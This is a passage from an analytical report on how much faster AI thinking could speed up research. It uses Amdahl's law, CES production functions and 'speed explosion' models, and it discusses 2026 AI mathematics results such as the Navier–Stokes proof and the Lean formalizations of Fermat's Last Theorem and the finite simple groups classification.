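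Zhang and colleagues gave the model up to 256 attempts at each problem. It solved 38% of the problems on a single attempt and 73% at least once in 256, so it could solve more than half of those it failed at first. The remaining 27% stayed unsolved after about 17 million tokens each, equivalent to between nine months and a little over two years of a person's work. An earlier version with less training solved only 57–59% at least once in 256 attempts, so better training let the model solve problems that the weaker version had not.

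Defenders of the argument usually reply that a model that can solve a problem at all will normally do so before a person does. A model that writes 100 tokens a second without a break produces 300 times as many in a day as a person who thinks at one token a second for eight hours. Even if only one in 300 of its tokens were useful, the model would finish at the same time as the person. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, largely because the agents take fewer steps.

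This reply is convincing for problems within the model's reach, and it is enough to support a large gain in ordinary research. But the claim about a thousand years depends on the mind eventually solving problems it has long failed to solve, and there is much less evidence for that.

### What would let long thought accumulate

Human researchers sometimes succeed after years on one problem, usually because they have broken it into smaller ones and kept the partial results, and a model needs some way to do the same.

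Memory is the most obvious limit. At 1 to 3 tokens a second, a work-year of thought takes 7 to 22 million tokens, while a million-token context like Claude Fable 5.2's holds two to seven working weeks. A model that thinks for longer has to drop or compress its earlier thinking. In Zhang and colleagues' system, each round receives only the previous attempt and one objection to it, so what the model learned in the third round may be gone by the tenth. This could be one reason the single chain stalled, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

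*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) proposes keeping a changing selection of the model's past thoughts in its working memory, so that it can reason past its context limit without retraining. The tests used small models, and the main aim was to keep accuracy stable as the chain of thought grew. The method makes long thought possible, but the model may still learn nothing from it.

Notes are more promising when the model can check them. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier system, Seed-Prover, that splits a mathematical proof into lemmas (smaller results used to prove the main one) and stores them so that it doesn't have to prove any of them twice. In a field without proofs, a wrong note could mislead the model in all the later work that relies on it, much as the irrelevant details misled Opus 4 about the fruit.

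The remaining possibility is for the model to learn as it works. A person's brain changes over years of research, but a model's weights normally stay fixed while it is running. Training can expand what a model is able to do, as the rise from under 60% to 73% shows. But that training used about 10,000 automatically graded problems, and when answers averaged 100,000 tokens, one training step took about four hours on 256 GPUs. A machine that had to learn this way would spend much of its time waiting for training to finish, and it would need a supply of problems that something outside it could grade.

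### How much time the tests cover

The tests in which longer thinking made results worse, or in which parallel chains did better, mostly used between a few thousand and 16,000 tokens, equivalent to at most about four and a half hours of human thought. The longest single chain in these experiments was 500,000 tokens, or a few working weeks. Only the tests that add up many separate attempts reach a year or more. METR's longest reliable comparisons with people cover around a working week, and most of the human times at that length are estimates. OpenAI's 88-hour run on the Navier–Stokes problem used thousands of agents and had no control condition.

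A thousand work-years is 50,000 working weeks, nearly 16 doublings beyond METR's latest horizon. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the trend would reach that length in less than five years. But the horizon has grown because companies keep releasing better models, and the speed argument is about a single mind that gets no cleverer. No controlled test has followed such a mind through even one subjective year of continuous work on a single problem.

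## Formal models of how much faster thinking shortens a project

A mind that thinks thousands of times faster than a person, at low cost and without running out of ideas, might still not finish its projects thousands of times sooner. How much sooner it finishes them depends on premise 5, that thinking is the main limit on the pace of research. Simple formulas give the gain for a project when the mix of thinking and other work is known. In these formulas, the effect of unlimited thinking ranges from doubling the pace of research to raising it without limit, depending mostly on how easily thinking can replace experiments.

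### Amdahl's law

Let p be the share of a project's duration in which progress waits on thinking. Everything else, such as growing cells, waiting for parts or running a machine, takes up the remaining 1 − p. A mind that thinks s times faster shortens the thinking from p to p/s and leaves the rest as it was. The project then takes (1 − p) + p/s of its original duration, so:

gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

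Suppose a three-year project is 90% thinking, which leaves 3.6 months of other work. If the thinking runs 10,000 times faster, it shrinks from 32.4 months to less than two and a half hours, and the project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold gain. If it runs a million times faster, the thinking takes 85 seconds, but the project still takes 3.6 months.

Most of the time saved comes from the first, modest speedup. Thinking nine times faster cuts the thinking to 3.6 months, the same as the rest of the work, and gives half the maximum speedup for the whole project. At 5 to 30 times human speed, the range estimated earlier for frontier models at standard speed, the project would take between ten months and a little under five. At 200 times, the top of the range for the fastest services, it would take less than 3.8 months. Even faster hardware could save at most another five days.

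The table shows how many times sooner a project finishes.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times | 10,000 times | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

Even if thinking took no time, a three-year project could finish a thousand times sooner only if everything else in it took at most 26 hours.

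The share p is a share of the project's calendar time, not of effort. Thinking that a researcher does while the cells are growing doesn't count towards it, because finishing it earlier would not end the project earlier. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky suggested that whether a field's laboratories close at night is a rough clue to what sets its pace. Telescopes and particle accelerators are scheduled for every minute, so the instruments must be the limit there, and astronomers who thought twice as fast would get no more telescope time. Most laboratories close so that people can sleep, and he inferred that most research is not limited by its instruments.

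This inference supports only a modest gain. If a laboratory's instruments are busy for all 40 hours that it is open each week, running them for all 168 hours can speed up its work by a factor of 4.2 before the instruments limit what faster thinking can add.

### A room where a year passes every day

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern asks how much pure thinking time is worth, using the example of a sealed room from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z*. The door opens once a day, and a year passes inside between openings, a speedup factor of 365.

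Gwern found surprisingly few good uses for the room. The people inside can't leave, and nothing can reach them until the door opens. A researcher whose hard drive fails may have to wait most of a year to replace it. Someone reviewing published studies of rats will often need a number that a paper leaves out, and can't email to ask for it. Nobody outside can point out mistakes, so a group may spend months on a dead end or reinvent something that is standard in another field. People also age inside, so a student could go in for three weeks and come out with several doctorates but 21 years older.

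Amdahl's law limits the gain even for people who bring everything they need into the room. Gwern imagined Google sending in its Android programmers and getting a year's worth of new code back the next day. People outside the room would still have to test the code in real conditions, review it and deliver it to customers. Computers in the room would be useful mainly for calculations whose steps have to happen in order. For other calculations, a company can usually run 365 cheap servers outside for a day instead of one server inside for a year.

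The best uses are those where being first is very valuable, such as a hedge fund's research, or where something needs to age. For example, a designer could find out in 27 years whether a clock will run for 10,000 years.

A mind running on a computer escapes four of the room's disadvantages:

- It can communicate. At 365 times human speed, a web page that takes one second to load seems to take six minutes, but that is much better than waiting for the door.
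- The outside economy supplies its electricity, chips and repairs, so running fast costs less and many more minds can do it.
- It can get new resources as it works, and it has options that people lack, such as running extra copies of itself.
- It doesn't age.

Gwern suspected that people who see little value in speed are imagining a fast mind locked in a room. This is a good reply to people who do imagine that, but it doesn't address the time needed to test the Android code, which would be just as long if a computer had written it.

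But a fast mind can use the waiting time for other work. In the three-year project above, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would spend less than two and a half hours of the 3.6 months thinking, so it could handle about 1,100 such projects at once. With enough laboratories for all the experiments, it would produce far more results per year. Each project would still take 3.6 months, though, so a line of research in which every project builds on the last would advance only ten times faster, no matter how many other lines the mind pursued.

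### When thinking can replace experiments

Amdahl's law treats the work in a project as fixed, so the project includes the same experiments however fast the thinking becomes. But a researcher with a century to think between two experiments would probably choose a different second experiment than a researcher with a weekend.

The computer scientist Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), described two effects of speeding up a mind while its surroundings stay the same. The mind receives less information per hour of its own time, so its decisions become less informed from its own point of view. It also has more time to consider each observation, so its decisions become better reasoned. Hutter thought there might be a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information, but he was much less sure of this than of the limit on how much information a slow mind can use.

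Economists have a formula that covers a range of possibilities, called a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)C^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of research, L is the amount of thinking, C is the amount of experimenting, and a is the weight on thinking. The number r determines how easily thinking and experimenting can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution between them is 1 ÷ (1 − r).

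Amdahl's law is the special case r = −1. With C fixed at 1, the formula becomes Y = 1 ÷ (a/L + (1 − a)), which is the earlier equation with a in place of p and L in place of s. Values of r above −1 mean that thinking can partly replace experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on whether AI could rapidly improve itself without new hardware, applies the formula to AI research. Experiments there mean experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. The note sets a at 0.5 and C at 1. If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as thinking grows, and Y approaches a ceiling:

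maximum Y = (1 − a)^(1/r)

At r = −1, the ceiling is 2, so unlimited thinking can only double the pace. At r = −0.2, the ceiling is 2^5, or 32. At r = 0, the formula becomes Y = L^a × C^(1 − a), which has no ceiling. There is also no ceiling when r is positive. The table gives the pace of research for several amounts of thinking, with the amount of experimenting unchanged.

| r | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
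|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | no ceiling |

If r = −1, experiments take up half the time and no amount of thinking shortens them. At r = −0.2, researchers can use extra thinking to choose better experiments, run smaller ones and stop hopeless ones early, but they still need some data, and the supply of data sets a maximum pace. At r = 0 or above, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments, though it may take a great deal. At r = 0, the pace rises with the square root of the amount of thinking, so a hundred times as much thinking makes progress ten times as fast.

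The rows start close together and diverge as the amount of thinking grows. Ten times the thinking raises the pace by a factor of 1.8 to 4.3, while 10,000 times raises it by a factor of 2 to 2,550. Even accurate observations of a modest speedup would therefore be little help in predicting a large one. Economists usually estimate r from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. Doubling the thinking would raise the pace by 33% if r were −1 and by 41% if r were 0, and real data are rarely clean enough to distinguish these cases, even though the pace has a ceiling in the first and none in the second.

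The ceiling also depends on the weight a, which Forethought treats as less important than r. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the ceiling from 32 to 100,000 at r = −0.2, but only from 2 to 10 at r = −1. A forecast that gives a ceiling for one value of r without explaining the choice of a is therefore of little use.

Estimates of r for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 if a is 0.5. One estimate for US manufacturing corresponds to −0.4 and a ceiling of 6. Forethought nevertheless favours a value between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. Its best reason is that the estimates come from firms that hired more workers, not from firms whose workers began to think faster. It also points out that r tends to be closer to zero over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganize to use whatever is plentiful. Fast minds might reorganize research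 within days.

A third, weaker reason in the note is that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, so r is probably above −0.3. This argument infers r from a belief about the ceiling, so it can't also be evidence about the ceiling. Direct estimates don't settle the matter yet. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reported that two versions of the same calculation for AI companies gave opposite answers.

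All these ceilings depend on the supply of experiments staying the same. Yudkowsky argued that it would grow, because people invest in whatever is holding them back. Nobody can buy faster brains for researchers, so there has been little reason to build instruments much faster than the people who use them. If thinking became plentiful, more money would go into instruments. He also raised the objection that building instruments takes much longer than rewriting a program, so the ceilings could still hold for a while.

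### One fast researcher against many slow ones

The production function counts only the total amount of thinking. A thousand copies at human speed and one mind running a thousand times faster both make L equal to 1,000. Yudkowsky gave the fullest account of why the fast mind should achieve more than the copies.

He described time as an economic resource, the ability of events to happen one after another, and called it "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. A long chain of such discoveries accounts for most of the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first, and a larger eleventh-century population could not have made them all at once.

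Computers have great serial depth, meaning they can complete long chains of steps in which each step depends on the one before. A conversation that ran without a break for 150,000 years, with a new remark every five seconds, would contain about a trillion remarks. Yudkowsky estimates that a processor from 2013 could carry out a hundred times as many sequential steps in one day. Each of those steps does far less than a remark, so the comparison doesn't measure how fast a machine thinks.

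His business example was the chip maker Intel, which could have afforded to double its research staff to try to bring out new chips twice as fast, but had not. He took this to mean that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on ones it had yet to make. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested to him that Intel may instead have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. In that case too, extra staff at Intel would not have helped much.

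Duplicated work also puts the copies at a disadvantage. Growth models usually include it by raising the number of researchers to a power λ of at most 1, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the stepping-on-toes effect. Speed carries no such penalty. If all the researchers in a field thought twice as fast and needed no experiments, they would make the same discoveries in the same order in half the time. So for pure thinking:

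pace of research = speedup factor × (number of researchers)^λ

A thousand copies are worth as much as one mind running 126 times faster if λ is 0.7, or 16 times faster if λ is 0.4. In the earlier choice between 48 copies at normal speed and one mind at eight times the speed, the fast mind is the better choice whenever λ is below about 0.54, even if all the work can be divided.

Yudkowsky believed that human science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. As evidence, he said that the years from 1970 to 2010 had not brought more change than those from 1930 to 1970, even though there were vastly more scientists. He admitted that this was an impression, and that he knew most fields only from a distance.

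He also described a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team that anyone could join over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part at some point, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and a few strong young players coordinated the discussion. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky attributed the win to the parts of one brain sharing information much more fully than people can by talking. The game is weak evidence for this, because most of the voters were not strong players and Kasparov, as Yudkowsky later learned, had been reading the team's forum.

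Much of this disadvantage is specific to humans, however. People spend years learning what their colleagues already know, and can share their thoughts only in words. An AI needs to learn something only once, because an operator can then copy it, and the copies might be able to exchange their internal states directly. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Solomonoff (1985) expected the parts of a large machine to cooperate so well that n times the computing power would produce much more than n times the science. If so, λ could be greater than 1, and copies would contribute more than the formula allows.

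Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* distinguishes soft limits on dividing up research, which would slow an explosion of AI progress, from hard limits, which would prevent one. It adds that research into better ways of dividing the work could loosen the limits. Better cooperation would reduce duplicated work, but some discoveries would still depend on earlier ones.

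### The speed explosion

In the models so far, the mind's speed stays the same throughout the project. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* points out that the production function is also static. It gives the output for one period but not how the ideas found in that period change the next. This matters most when the research is meant to make thinking faster.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called the resulting feedback a "speed explosion". Suppose that chip speed doubles after every 18 months of designers' work, the doubling time that Hutter gives for computing power, and that machines of human ability take over the designing. The first doubling takes them 18 months. They then think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of subjective time take only nine months on the clock, and the 18 after that take four and a half:

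total = 18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … months

Half of this total is 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + …, which is the same series without its first term, so the first term of 18 months must be the other half and the total is 36 months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into those three years. Chalmers assumed a doubling time of two years, which gives a total of four years. The machines would pass 1,000 times human speed after ten doublings, about a day before the three years ended. With human designers, the same ten doublings would take fifteen years, as Bostrom's plan of waiting for faster hardware implies.

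Chalmers traced the argument to Solomonoff's 1985 article and to one by Yudkowsky from 1996. Solomonoff's own equations, however, are about adding researchers, not speeding them up:

growth of the research community per year = spending × computing power per dollar

growth rate of computing power per dollar = constant × size of the research community

Computing power per dollar doubles every four years with the community at its human size, and every two years with twice as many researchers, human and artificial. As computing power gets cheaper, the same spending buys more artificial researchers, who make it improve faster still. If each year's spending would buy artificial researchers equal to a tenth of the original community at the starting price, the community becomes infinite after about 11 years. Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations have stopped being valid,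 and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in that time. His version assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, which would not happen if they duplicated each other's work, a problem that the version with faster researchers avoids.

Both versions need each round of improvement to take less time than the last, with no minimum. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time approaches zero quickly enough. Periods of 18, 9, 6, 4.5 and 3.6 months, where the nth lasts 18/n months, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. In the original series, the machines would have 26 hours to design, manufacture and install the tenth generation of chips, and 90 seconds to do the same for the twentieth.

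Factories can't keep up with that schedule. As Hutter notes, machines in factories have to make the new hardware, though fast designers could also improve the factories. Suppose, for illustration, that manufacturing takes 3 of the 18 months and can't be shortened. The doubling periods are then 18, 10.5, 6.75 months and so on, never falling below three. Ten doublings take five years instead of three, and after that speed doubles about every three months. Amdahl's law applies again, since the fixed sixth of the original period means that speed can double at most six times as often. Speed no longer reaches infinity, but it still increases a thousandfold ten years sooner than it would with human designers.

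Two other assumptions affect the result even more:

- Each doubling must not become much harder than the one before. If every doubling takes twice as much thinking as the last, the designers' extra speed exactly cancels the extra work, and each period lasts 18 months for ever. According to Ord, chip progress has in fact required growing amounts of both labour and capital.
- Each generation must make one chain of thought run twice as fast. Erdil's figure for Nvidia chips was only about 25%. If that is all 18 months of work can achieve, each period is four fifths as long as the last, and the series adds up to seven and a half years.

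Even with perfect factories, physics would eventually stop the speed doublings. Twenty doublings would make the machines a million times faster and already bring them up against the limits set by light speed and heat. Chalmers accepted that physical law rules out infinite speed, but thought it unlikely that the human brain is anywhere near the limit. Speed could therefore rise far beyond human levels before levelling off.

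Yudkowsky had given up on this version of the argument by 2013. He noted that the serial speed of chips had barely increased since 2004, and he expected an AI to improve its own algorithms or spread to more of the existing hardware before waiting for new factories. Software can change faster than chips, but it also has a generation time, because developers have to train each new model before it can help design the next. Ord expects that training time to reach a minimum too. Progress would speed up while training times were getting shorter, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off as the systems approached whatever limits remained.

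## Case reports from mathematics

Mathematicians need almost no experiments. Thinking makes up nearly all of their projects, so by Amdahl's law, faster thinking could shorten those projects greatly. This makes mathematics the closest existing test of whether a machine could do years of thinking in days. In 2026, AI systems finished three large mathematical projects in days or weeks. However, the argument depends on fast chains of thought, not just many copies working in parallel.

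### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. It describes the work as follows:

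1. On September 1, OpenAI researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and a few others, and gave different versions of each question to different groups of agents.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier, related problem in about 50 hours. They showed that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down with no outside force at all.
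3. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to collect the most useful insights and passed these on. They also switched to a further trained version of the model during the run.
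5. On September 5, about 88 hours after the first launch, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

So people chose the problem, decided when to concentrate on it and controlled what the groups learned from each other. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but also says that OpenAI's mathematicians directed them. The change of model makes the run a less clean test of longer thinking (premise 4).

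### How much of the run was serial

OpenAI did not publish the model's speed, so separating the effect of speed from the effect of running many copies requires assumed rates. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second, at the low end for leading models at standard speed, it would write about 16 million tokens in 88 hours. A person who thinks at one token a second would need 2.2 work-years of 2,000 hours to match that, and 10,000 such agents would do 22,000 work-years of thinking.

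Hour for hour, the whole group would think 500,000 times as fast as one person:

50 (speed of each chain) × 10,000 (number of chains) = 500,000

OpenAI's token count is consistent with this illustration. The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, or 13 million each if 10,000 agents shared them equally. Over 88 hours, each agent would have averaged 41 tokens a second. The agents that started from the Euler solution had at most 38 hours left. If all the tokens came from those hours, the average was 95 a second per agent, and both speeds are ordinary for 2026.

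The table converts these tokens into human thought at several assumed rates.

| Assumed speed of human thought | One agent's 13 million tokens | All 130 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token a second | 1.8 work-years | 18,000 work-years |
| 3 tokens a second | 0.6 work-years | 6,000 work-years |
| 10 tokens a second | 9 working weeks | 1,800 work-years |
| 100 tokens a second | 36 hours | 180 work-years |

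The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages, so one agent could continue another's line of reasoning. That doesn't make the longest possible chain of reasoning any longer, because every step still has to fit within the same 88 hours. A few agents may have run much faster than the average. At 750 tokens a second, the speed of OpenAI's Ultrafast service for GPT-5.6 Sol, one chain could reach 33 work-years of human thought, counting each token as one second. But 130 billion tokens would be enough for only about 550 agents writing at that speed for the full 88 hours.

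If a person thinks at one token a second, the run therefore compressed perhaps two years of serial thought into 88 hours, and less if people think faster. Nearly all the rest of the thinking came from copies. The run supports premise 4 in one respect, because the agents used one hard result, the Euler solution, to reach a harder one within days.

Nobody knows whether the problem needed 10,000 agents. The Euler run took more than half as long with a hundredth as many agents, and OpenAI did not repeat either run with a different number. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on what copies add. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of agents that shared their findings solved as many tasks as four times as many agents working separately, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. In another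 test, agents had to produce the smallest possible program that recognizes handwritten digits. Four communicating agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the best previous solution.

Park and colleagues also found that separate agents can do better when computing power is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress. Famous open problems often lack such a measure, since a promising partial argument may lead nowhere. OpenAI's method of trying many approaches separately and then sharing the best insights is sensible for such problems, but people had to organize it.

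### What happened before the clock started

The 88 hours may leave out some of the thinking behind the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said in a statement in Scientific American that he and Levent Alpöge, a fellow mathematician employed by Anthropic, had made significant progress on the problem in August. He alleged that rumours of their method reached OpenAI, which then used its model to finish the proof.

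OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said that the model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means. But Scientific American also reported that OpenAI's solution to the full Navier–Stokes problem followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority on a version of the Euler problem with an outside force, and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. OpenAI cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

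If Buckmaster is right, the agents started with an idea that had taken other people weeks or longer to develop, so getting from the first idea to the proof took more than 88 hours. Even if OpenAI is right, its researchers started with a rumour that such problems had become solvable. Such a rumour helps to justify spending what Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports as "millions of dollars" on one attempt.

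### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, after years of work. In August 2026, agents running Anthropic's model Claude translated a simplified version of the proof into Lean. This is slow work for people because published proofs skip steps that specialists can fill in, and Lean requires every step. *Prove2Me* (2026), a paper about the platform the agents used, says that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard has five years of funding for a project to do the same translation.

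Anthropic reports that dozens of agents did the work in 11 days, producing about six billion output tokens and 13 million lines of code. At one token a second, that many tokens would take more than 800 work-years of thought. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents which parts to do first.

The agents also had a great deal of earlier work to build on, including Lean's main mathematics library and 106 files adapted from Buzzard's project and one other. Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what was finished and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps every statement to the smaller statements it depends on. The 11-day figure starts with the run on that platform, so it seems to leave out the failed attempts.

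The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* at first looks like a long serial chain. On the ninth day, all sixteen steps of one part of the argument were in place but still depended on a single more basic result that had not been proved. On the evening of the eleventh day, an agent proved the last open statement, and within a minute the platform marked everything that depended on it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

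But the agents did not have to work in that order, because the published proof gave them most of the intermediate results in advance. One agent could assume step nine and prove step ten while another was still proving step nine. Checking a known proof is therefore much easier to divide among agents than finding a new one, where nobody can start on step ten before knowing what step nine is. Checking also leaves out the search for the right approach, which presumably took most of Wiles's years.

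Some of the thinking in the timeline did build on earlier thinking. The agents had expected one step to take weeks, but it took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because the agent that did it found that one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run that tested how far the work could be divided. Its 1,000 agents produced the proof in 28.7 hours, nine times faster than the first run, with a third of the tokens and no researcher steering them. One agent led, and the other 999 took tasks from a shared database. This suggests that little of the original 11 days went to steps that had to be done in sequence. However, the second run used a newer model, and Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first run, so the larger number of agents doesn't fully explain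 the shorter time.

Each of the 1,000 agents wrote only about 2 million tokens, or 19 a second on average. That is well below the 103 a second measured for the released model, so the agents probably spent much of their time waiting for Lean, for other agents or for something to do. Even mathematics includes some work, such as ordinary computing, that faster thinking doesn't shorten. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

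Buzzard praised the result, but The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also said we learn nothing about mathematics from it. In a passage quoted on Hacker News (2026), he wrote that for his own project he had promised his funder less of the proof than Claude completed, but also several other things that remain to be done.

### A 15,000-page proof in 24 days

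In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem that classifies them probably has the longest proof people have ever written. The proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that translated the whole proof into Lean in 24 days.

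Humans played a larger part than in Anthropic's project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors from mathematics and engineering in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and say that the agents started from a blueprint of the whole argument. Axiom also consulted several of the group theorists whose work the classification depends on.

The agents could not simply copy the old proof, because the work exposed 34 noteworthy places where the published arguments needed repair or change, besides many misprints and other small errors. The most serious was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the new proof takes a different route. The project also produced a new result in group theory, so it included some discovery, though within a plan that mathematicians had spent decades making.

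The table gives the most that one unbroken chain could have written in each project, assuming 50 tokens a second without a pause.

| Project | Time | Agents | Longest chain | In work-years at 1 token a second | In work-years at 3 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations | 50 hours | nearly 100 | 9 million tokens | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours | about 10,000 | 16 million | 2.2 | 0.7 |
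| Fermat, first run | 11 days | dozens | 48 million | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Fermat, second run | 28.7 hours | 1,000 | 5 million | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Finite simple groups | 24 days | dozens | 104 million | 14 | 4.8 |

The two longest chains come from the first Fermat run and the classification, where the agents needed them least. No chain in any of these projects comes close to a thousand subjective years. The Navier–Stokes project is the best evidence that a chain of a few subjective years or less can be enough for a very hard problem, if thousands of other chains run in parallel.

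### Hundreds of other problems

Counting results across the whole field helps check whether the three famous successes are exceptions. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. Of the top 300, 95 were resolved in the same six months, which would take more than 25 years at the normal rate.

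This is strong evidence that AI has greatly raised the pace of results in mathematics, but much weaker evidence about serial speed. Most of these problems don't depend on one another, so a laboratory can work on hundreds at once by running copies of a model at ordinary speed. The pace also reflects a backlog of problems that had built up over decades before the new models arrived. If the models solve the problems within their reach first, the pace will fall until better models arrive.

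Most solutions took far less computing than the one for Navier–Stokes. Binder estimates that finding a solution cost an average of $110 for nine problems with usable data, compared with $2.7 million for Navier–Stokes. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed for ten results OpenAI published in August would have cost about $2,000 in total.

The largest set of results came on October 6, when OpenAI released papers on 372 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), each result used an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. Binder's rough minimum for a person to solve a problem of this kind is 0.37 years of full-time research, or about 740 hours. If the three hours were elapsed time, the model was about 250 times faster than that person. But a single chain of reasoning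 at 50 tokens a second produces only 540,000 tokens in three hours, so ChatGPT Pro must have generated tokens faster, run several chains at once, or both.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372 of them. It said the model had fully solved 63% of those 372 and had solved special cases of another 27%, so the model fully solved about 6% of the whole set. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three of the papers that came without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

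Such figures for failure are rare, because companies have more reason to announce a proof than a week without results. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort also had failures. Its agents used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems they attempted, including 170 billion on problems other than Navier–Stokes. The only result OpenAI announced from those other problems was the Euler solution. This doesn't show that the other Millennium problems were out of the model's reach, because researchers moved agents away from them early. But an estimate of how much a fast mind can do in 88 hours should include the lines of reasoning that produced no result.

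### Solving problems and understanding them

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), published in September, twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, objected to the use of famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Collas (2026) had made a similar point in August in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calling theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its product.

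Some of the new proofs give mathematicians ideas they can use. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called two of OpenAI's October solutions "deeply creative" because they applied a technique from his own work to two very different problems. Other proofs are hard to learn from. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the mathematician Melissa Lee on a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

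If the goal is human understanding, part of every project still runs at human speed. Suppose people would need seven years to find a proof and another six months to understand it. A machine that found the proof in four days would shorten the project from seven and a half years to just over six months, a factor of about 15, and finding it instantly would barely increase that factor.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 October results could do many new things with them, some of practical value. This is one of his reasons for keeping human understanding central. He notes, however, that people could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. Research could then continue without waiting for human readers, as it did when OpenAI gave its agents the Euler solution and they used it to solve Navier–Stokes within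 two days.

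## Studies of how much AI speeds up AI research

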